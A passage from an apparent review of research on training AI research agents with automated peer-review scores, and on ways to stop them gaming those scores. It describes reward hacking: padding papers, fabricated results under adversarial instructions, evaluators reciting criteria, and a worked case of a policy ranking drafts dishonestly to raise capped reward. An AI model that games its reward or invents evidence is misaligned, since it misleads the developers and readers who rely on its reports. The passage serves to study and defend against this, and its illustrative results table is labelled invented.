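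Across ten papers, the automated and human overall ratings had a correlation of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be anything from mild disagreement to strong agreement. Correlations were higher for soundness (0.77) and contribution (0.84). If they hold up in a larger sample, they would be a reason to use scores for separate criteria instead of the overall rating.

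Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated review may be useful for coarse filtering. Their design can't test this, because nobody gave the 27 rejected papers to human reviewers. If those papers were as bad as the accepted ones, the filter achieved nothing. Telling the reviewers that the papers were AI-generated may also have made their reviews harsher.

### The AI Scientist at a workshop

For *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers by a later version of The AI Scientist for peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and other limitations of deep learning. The organizers had agreed, and reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones.

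People chose the three papers by filtering the system's output at each stage. They looked for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and did what the idea required, and correct formatting. They did not edit the papers and do not list review scores among their criteria.

One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two papers were not good enough for acceptance.

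The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so on average about two of three typical papers would be accepted. If each paper independently had a 70% chance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time. The result is consistent with papers of ordinary workshop quality, but it does not show that the system usually reaches that level. Yamada and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. They list naive ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common problems.

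The same team measured progress with an automated reviewer, whose scores rose when The AI Scientist used newer language models or ran more experiments for each paper. Yamada and colleagues take this as strong evidence that future versions will do better. This is plausible because better models can write more reliable code and extra experiments can improve the research. But the workshop reviewed only three papers, too few to confirm the trend. The automated reviewer also accepted about half of the ICLR 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, so it may give higher scores to papers that only look better.

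### Revising papers until the score rises

Some systems use reviews to revise a paper instead of to train a policy. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B, a language model, both reviewed and edited 984 papers. About a third were rejected submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, and the rest had been accepted to ACL 2025. In each of ten rounds, the model reviewed the current version and proposed an edit in response. Qwen also checked the edits and blocked kinds that the experiment did not allow.

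Hatzel and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first allowed only cosmetic changes. The default set listed the same permitted edits, such as simplifying or clarifying a passage, but neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The adversarial set told the model to do whatever it took to get the paper accepted, and allowed it to invent evidence and better results.

They report that this kind of revision can work in specific scenarios, raising the overall score for 36% of the papers. The figure is hard to interpret without the share of papers whose scores fell, since some scores would rise by chance even without edits.

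Qwen also wasn't a particularly good stand-in for human reviewers. Across five review prompts, its average error in predicting human scores was 0.74 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for guessing 2.5 every time. An author who followed its advice would have been pursuing a score only loosely linked to what people thought of the paper.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated repeated rounds of review and revision for 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and, for comparison, papers that an AI research agent wrote on the same topics. The agent predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper, read a simulated author's reply and could then change their scores. Papers averaging at least 6 were accepted, and the agent revised the rest in response to the reviews, for up to six rounds.

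In the first round, the automated reviewers scored the AI-written paper higher in 66% of comparisons on the same topic, and the human paper higher in 26%. Human evaluators did not favor the AI-written papers. They also saw value in some human papers that the automated reviewers kept scoring low despite several revisions, including papers that discussed risk or fairness. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the automated reviewers' bias toward the style of AI-written text, which was more concise and used more varied vocabulary, and against critical statements.

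More encouragingly, revision significantly raised automated scores for both human-written and AI-written papers, and human evaluators also found that quality had improved. This is evidence that automated reviews can help authors produce papers that people prefer. It is weaker evidence of better research, because the agent revising the papers ran no experiments. It could explain a method more clearly, add a missing comparison with earlier work or fix an argument, but any new experimental result would have been predicted, not measured.

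### Polish, substance and the comparisons that are missing

The table separates optimization from later judgment. The automated scores come from different reviewers and scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Case | What guided optimization or selection | Automated result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, training | CycleReviewer's overall rating | 5.12 to 5.36 | No ratings from before training |
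| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | CycleReviewer's overall rating | 5.36 to 7.02 | 4.8 |
| FARS | An internal check of research proposals | 5.00 | 3.23, with access to code and logs |
| MLReplicate | Acceptance by automated reviewers | 10 of 37 accepted | Between borderline reject and reject |
| The AI Scientist at the workshop | People's choice by topic, code and formatting | Not a stated criterion | One of three above the threshold |
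| Review Arcade | Ten rounds of automated reviews | Higher for 36% of papers in specific scenarios | The 36% covers only automated scores |
| LLM-REVal, first versions | No optimization | AI-written papers won 66% of comparisons | No preference for AI-written papers |
| LLM-REVal, revisions | Up to six rounds of automated reviews | Significant rise | Improved quality |

*Review Arcade* most directly supports the claim that systems can raise their scores by improving a paper's presentation rather than its research. The model could not run new experiments under any of the three sets of instructions, so any edits that raised a score did so through better presentation or, under the adversarial instructions, fabrication. The 36% figure does not show whether human reviewers would have been equally impressed.

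The first round of *LLM-REVal* adds a comparison with people, who did not share the automated reviewers' preference. This is direct evidence that those reviewers reward something that people do not. However, the AI-written papers differed from the human ones in their ideas as well as their style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of polish. In *MLReplicate*, automated reviewers failed in a simpler way by accepting an unfinished paper with obvious gaps in its experiments.

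CycleResearcher's results fit the claim but do not prove it. Because the results in its papers were invented, training could improve the ideas and planned experiments but not the findings. The experts scored its papers highest on presentation (2.8) and lowest on contribution (2.2), and the FARS reviewers ranked the two the same way. CycleReviewer also scored accepted human papers highest on presentation and lowest on contribution, but the gap was smaller (2.91 and 2.72). FARS also fits the claim, but its developers did not optimize for the Stanford reviewer's scores, so its papers cannot show what effect that would have.

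None of these studies had people check the experiments in comparable papers from before and after optimization, which would be necessary to test whether the research itself improved. The human ratings in *LLM-REVal* show that revision can make papers better to read, and perhaps better argued. The experts in the LDC study saw gains in novelty and feasibility but not in effectiveness. Extra experiments may well have improved The AI Scientist's research, but the evidence for that trend is an automated score.

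The clearest examples of worthwhile research come from FARS, whose reviewers could check the experiments. One paper tested whether correcting a language model's bias towards certain positions in its input would make the attention sorting technique work in a single pass. The paper reported that it did not. Three reviewers gave the paper 6, 6 and 4, and praised the evidence that this bias alone does not explain why the technique needs several passes.

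## Ways to make the reward depend more on substance

The FARS reviewers had the code and logs, but most scorers in training loops have only the text. A capped reward or a minimum soundness score limits the harm from such a scorer's mistakes, but developers can also try to make the scorer more accurate. Wording, noise, systematic errors and unchecked claims distort scores in different ways, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

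### Neutral rewriting and a separate quality judge

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model was trained on each rater's ratings. These are individuals' ratings of short ideas, not peer reviews of papers.

Before the reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain, restrained wording. The rewriter removes promotional phrases and unsupported certainty, and its instructions are to leave the scientific content alone. A separate quality judge, also a language model, scores the idea from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. If *q_d* is the score on dimension *d*, the reward is

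$$R=s_{\text{taste}}-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

A weakness on one dimension can lower the score by up to one point. Gu and colleagues tested the system's parts by removing them one at a time and comparing the resulting ideas with those of the full system.

| Part removed | Full system preferred | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 | 91% | 82% to 95% |
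| Reward model for taste | 51 of 76 | 67% | 56% to 77% |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 | 59% | 48% to 70% |

The quality judge clearly matters, but the benefit of rewriting is uncertain. If rewriting made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 would occur about 14% of the time. The policy's output may also have needed little rewriting, because its instructions already called for plain language without promotional framing.

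GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose ratings were used to train the reward, made all of these comparisons. It preferred the full system's ideas nine times out of ten over those from the policy trained without the quality judge, even though that policy was trained mainly to score well on a model of Terra's ratings. Scoring well on the learned model was evidently not enough to win Terra's preference. The comparisons don't show whether people would have noticed the same improvement.

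The two PhD researchers compared their own policies' ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, and preferred their policies' ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, which is also compatible with chance. Models trained on other models' ratings could be poor substitutes for people. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched the second researcher's ranking of pairs of ideas only 46% of the time, compared with 80% for the one trained on that researcher's own ratings. Part of this gap may exist because only the Haiku-trained reward model also received a literature review.

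Rewriting does not fully prevent a policy from exploiting the reward. The quality judge reads the original wording, so persuasive prose could still reduce the penalties. The rewriter also preserves the idea's claims, including false ones, and cannot disclose a weakness that the policy left out. In a full paper, it might remove a necessary qualification or repair a confusing explanation, and the policy would then lose the reward it deserves for clear writing. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that how well rewriting preserves content still needs to be tested.

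### Limits on length

In TIGER, the length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters and rises steadily to two points at 4,000. A 3,000-character idea therefore loses one point, while training raised the average taste score for Terra by only 0.57. Padding an idea beyond 2,000 characters is thus unlikely to raise its reward.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans and gave it less reward if the final plan exceeded 750 words. They did not limit the length of the model's thinking. In early experiments, training had made the plans much longer. A longer plan covers more of the points on a grader's list, and language models that act as judges tend to favour length.

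A model trained as an evaluator can also exploit its reward. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a model to explain and score scientific texts. In early experiments, the model sometimes exploited the reward by discussing only the scoring criteria, and sometimes kept writing until it reached the maximum length. The researchers added a penalty that grows as a response becomes too short or too long. This penalty applies to the evaluator's output, so developers who used the model to score papers would need a separate length limit for the papers.

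A length limit removes the reward for padding, but a policy can still replace a discussion of limitations with an impressive derivation of the same length. Goel and colleagues found that plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail despite a length limit.

### More reviewers and authors' own rankings

Adding reviewers reduces noise, but each new one helps less than the last. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, the mean of *n* reviewers correlates with the average that an unlimited number would give at

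$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

With *r* at 0.3, roughly the value for NeurIPS, this gives:

| Reviewers per paper | Correlation with the long-run average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.93 |

Going from one reviewer to two reduces the random error in a paper's score more than going from eight to 16. Extra reviewers are most useful when the scores decide between a few finished papers. A developer fitting a reward model may do better to spread the same number of reviews over more papers, because random errors average out during training. Preferences that the reviewers share still affect the scores in both cases.

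Authors could also help reduce noise, since they know more about their papers than reviewers do. The isotonic mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, asks authors with several submissions to rank them. It then finds the scores closest to the reviewers' scores that respect the ranking. If paper 1 is the author's favourite and *y_i* is the review score of paper *i*, the adjusted scores *z_i* minimize

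$$\sum_i (z_i-y_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_n$$

Suppose an author ranks three papers from best to worst, and their review scores are 5, 7 and 4, in that order. The first two scores contradict the ranking, so the mechanism replaces both with their average, 6, and leaves the third at 4.

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested the mechanism by surveying authors at that conference and comparing the adjusted scores with the raw ones. The main concern in *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the experiment, is that the benefits may be uneven. Two commentators, Wang and Ren, accept that the mechanism improves scores but warn that authors with many papers may gain most, because a longer ranking contains more information. *Rejoinder* suggests that voluntary participation made this difference look larger than it would with more participants.

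A developer could use such rankings to clean up the scores of human papers before fitting a reward model. Asking a policy to rank its own drafts is riskier. The adjustment never changes the total of the scores, so if the reward is the plain total, the ranking doesn't affect it. If each draft's reward is capped, a dishonest ranking can increase the total reward. For example, if two drafts score 8 and 4 and the cap is 6, an honest ranking gives a reward of 6 + 4 = 10. If the policy reverses the ranking, the mechanism changes both scores to 6 and the reward rises to 12.

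### Ensembles, drift limits and fresh reviews

More reviews cannot correct a reward model that makes the same mistake every time. Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model's quirks. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that this reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A policy trained against one reward model did not necessarily score better on another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even separately pretrained members shared some errors that the policy exploited.

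Reward models trained on the same ICLR reviews would probably all learn that longer papers do better, so averaging their scores would leave that preference in place. If five models overvalue a long derivation by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, a policy can gain 0.3 points by including one when the reward is their average score, and 0.1 points even when it is their lowest.

Running several large models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarizes designs that need less, including one in which the models share most of a network and differ only in their final layers, and another that averages the parameters of several models into one. The more the models share, the less likely they are to make different mistakes, so these designs may give less protection.

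Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{limited}}=R-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A larger penalty weight β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy π₀. This makes extreme exploitation less likely, but the penalty is the same whether the policy is learning to pad its papers or to design better experiments.

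Goel and colleagues trained a small policy with and without a KL penalty. Claude Sonnet 4, which did not provide the training reward, judged that the policy's plans satisfied 12.0% of the grading criteria before training, 23.3% after training with the penalty, and 29.7% after training without it. The penalty therefore reduced the improvement by more than a third. The researchers inspected the plans and saw no obvious exploitation. Gu and colleagues also trained TIGER without a limit on drift.

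Stopping training early has a similar effect to limiting drift, if developers know when to stop. In the main run by Goel and colleagues, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's scores began to diverge from them around step 120, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

Developers could also collect human reviews of the policy's latest papers and retrain the reward model on them. A reward model fitted only to human-written papers has had no training on papers padded by a policy. If reviewers score padded papers lower, the retrained model will learn to do the same. CycleResearcher and TIGER kept their reward models frozen, so they don't show how well this works. At two hours per review, three reviews each of 50 drafts would take 300 hours, and the policy would soon be producing papers unlike those 50. New reviews also can't correct the reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers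 believe an invented result, retraining will reinforce the reward for it.

### Reviewers that gather evidence

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) try to make an automated reviewer check claims before judging them. Their system reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It marks each claim as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and can change the label as it reads further. For instance, if the introduction promises a method that works across many domains, the system can look through the experiments, find that they cover only one, and record the gap. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

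Two human reviewers audited 120 points from its reviews. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries matched the paper. Some errors came from reading the wrong row or column of a table, and others from adding an explanation that was not in the paper. Overall, 84.2% of the points passed both checks. Citing the log makes a judgment easier to check but does not guarantee that it is right.

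In 115 papers with one deliberate logical error each, ProReviewer mentioned 27% of the errors as weaknesses. The best alternative, which used a model about 50 times as large, mentioned 21%. A version of CycleReviewer trained on the same data as ProReviewer mentioned only 2%. Using such a model as a reward is worrying because it would give a paper with a broken argument much the same review as a sound one. Even ProReviewer failed to mention most of the errors, including some it had recorded in its log. The test did not measure whether finding an error lowered the paper's score.

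ProReviewer takes only the manuscript's text as input, so it cannot inspect figures. It can detect that two numbers conflict, but not that both were invented. Its training reward includes a bonus for matching the average human rating, so it may also learn reviewers' preferences for length or positive results.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a reviewer search earlier papers as well. The training system compares each reference in a review with the search log and penalizes the reviewer for citing a paper that it did not retrieve. This raised the measure of genuine references from −0.82 to 0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a genuine reference may not support the criticism attached to it.

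InternReviewer also earns a point for taking between four and six steps, which corresponds to one or two searches, and loses reward for taking more or fewer. After training, it scored the maximum on this measure, which shows that it had learned to search the expected number of times, but not that the searches were useful. Most of the remaining reward depends on similarity to human reviews. The system also removes appendices before the reviewer sees a paper, so the reviewer would miss any flaw in them.

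Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require code and logs with every AI-written paper, since these can reveal faults that don't show in the paper. Developers can require them more easily than conferences can, because they run the experiments on their own computers. The software that runs the experiments should write the logs, because a policy that writes its own could leave out failed runs. A policy could still learn to produce code that confuses the auditor, and each check adds to the cost of training.

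### Rubrics drawn from published papers

A rubric replaces a general impression with a list of specific requirements. Goel and colleagues had a language model extract a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of several thousand papers. A frozen copy of the original policy then graded new plans. A plan got credit for meeting a requirement only if the relevant part also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus any penalty for length or format.

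One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. The plan had to include a way to explore varied uses of each tool and a rule for deciding when to stop revising, so confident prose alone should not meet the requirements.

Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing a model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and scored them 7.9 out of 10 on average, up from 7.3. Their preference is better evidence of improvement than a rise in an automated score, because the training reward did not come from them. The experts also judged 84% of the requirements to be necessary for a good plan.

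However, the experts preferred the trained model's plan for feasibility in only 36% of comparisons, and for clarity about what to do in 44%. The paper-specific requirements list what a plan should include, so a model can raise its reward by adding steps. One of the general guidelines concerned cost and effort, but the training grader applied it poorly. Its efficiency scores rose while those given by Claude fell.

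A policy can also meet some requirements by repeating the goal. For example, the goal about tool documentation asked for a fully automated method, and so did the first requirement. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 31.3% of the requirements in Goel and colleagues' machine learning test set could be inferred from the goal alone. Some overlap is reasonable because a plan should follow its instructions, but it leaves fewer requirements that test whether the policy can plan.

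PaperGym takes its questions from a paper's goal and background, and its reference answers from the methods and experiments. This reduced the share of inferable requirements to 3.7%, according to the language model that also wrote them. In three-way comparisons judged only by language models, a policy trained on the new data won 58% of the time against the original model and a policy trained on another set of rubrics. Requirements that closely follow one paper's method could also penalize a different plan that would work equally well.

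### Scoring the plan before the results

Goel and colleagues scored plans that nobody had carried out, so the policy could not raise its reward by inventing results or hiding failures. With registered reports, journals likewise review human researchers' plans before the results exist. A developer could extend this approach to finished papers by fixing the plan's score before the experiments begin and later subtracting points if the report does not match the logs. An agent that planned to test 20 variants would then get the same score whether none of them worked or one did, as long as it reported all 20.

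Such a policy could still learn to write plans that sound rigorous but fail in practice. Goel and colleagues consider carrying out a plan the ideal test, but they say it is too slow and expensive for most open-ended research. Reviewers of plans may also undervalue very novel ideas, as the medical school experiment suggested. Goel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having people choose the goal and judge whether it is novel and worthwhile.

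### A test protocol

Developers can test whether any of these methods works by using reviewers who played no part in training the reward. They should save the policy before training and at several stages during it, then have each version write papers from the same new prompts. Reviewers should rate each paper without knowing which stage it comes from, first from the text alone and again after reading the code and logs. Papers chosen at random show the effect of training, while a separate set of best-of-*n* winners would show the effect of selection.

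The table shows invented results for such a test, with all ratings out of 10.

| Stage of training | Reward model | Reviewers, text only | Reviewers, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Early | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Middle | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Late | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Training improves the research at first. Between the early and middle stages, the papers become more persuasive but not better, and after that only the reward model's scores rise. A developer with these results should go back to the early version. A developer who compared only the start with the end would miss almost all of the improvement, and one who used only ratings of the text would judge the middle and late versions equally good and both better than the early one.

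The test needs enough papers to detect realistic differences. If reviewers choose between pairs of papers and their choices are independent, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%. Detecting a preference of 70% with the same probability takes about 47. With the 76 comparisons used for TIGER, the true preference would have to be about 66% to have that chance of being detected, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from rewriting.

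Developers should test the scorer on some papers with known flaws. They can copy a sound paper and make one change in each copy, such as an invented table, an undisclosed smaller dataset or an error in the main proof. Each of these changes should lower the score. Other copies should only reword the text or add 3,000 words of repetition, and their scores should rise no more than any gain in readability justifies. Developers should repeat the test with papers from each stage of training, because a flaw that the scorer detects in a human paper may be harder to detect in the policy's later writing.

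If developers repeatedly use the same reviewers to choose the best version, they will start to select for those reviewers' mistakes. Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to decide when to stop training and brought in their human experts only once, at the end.
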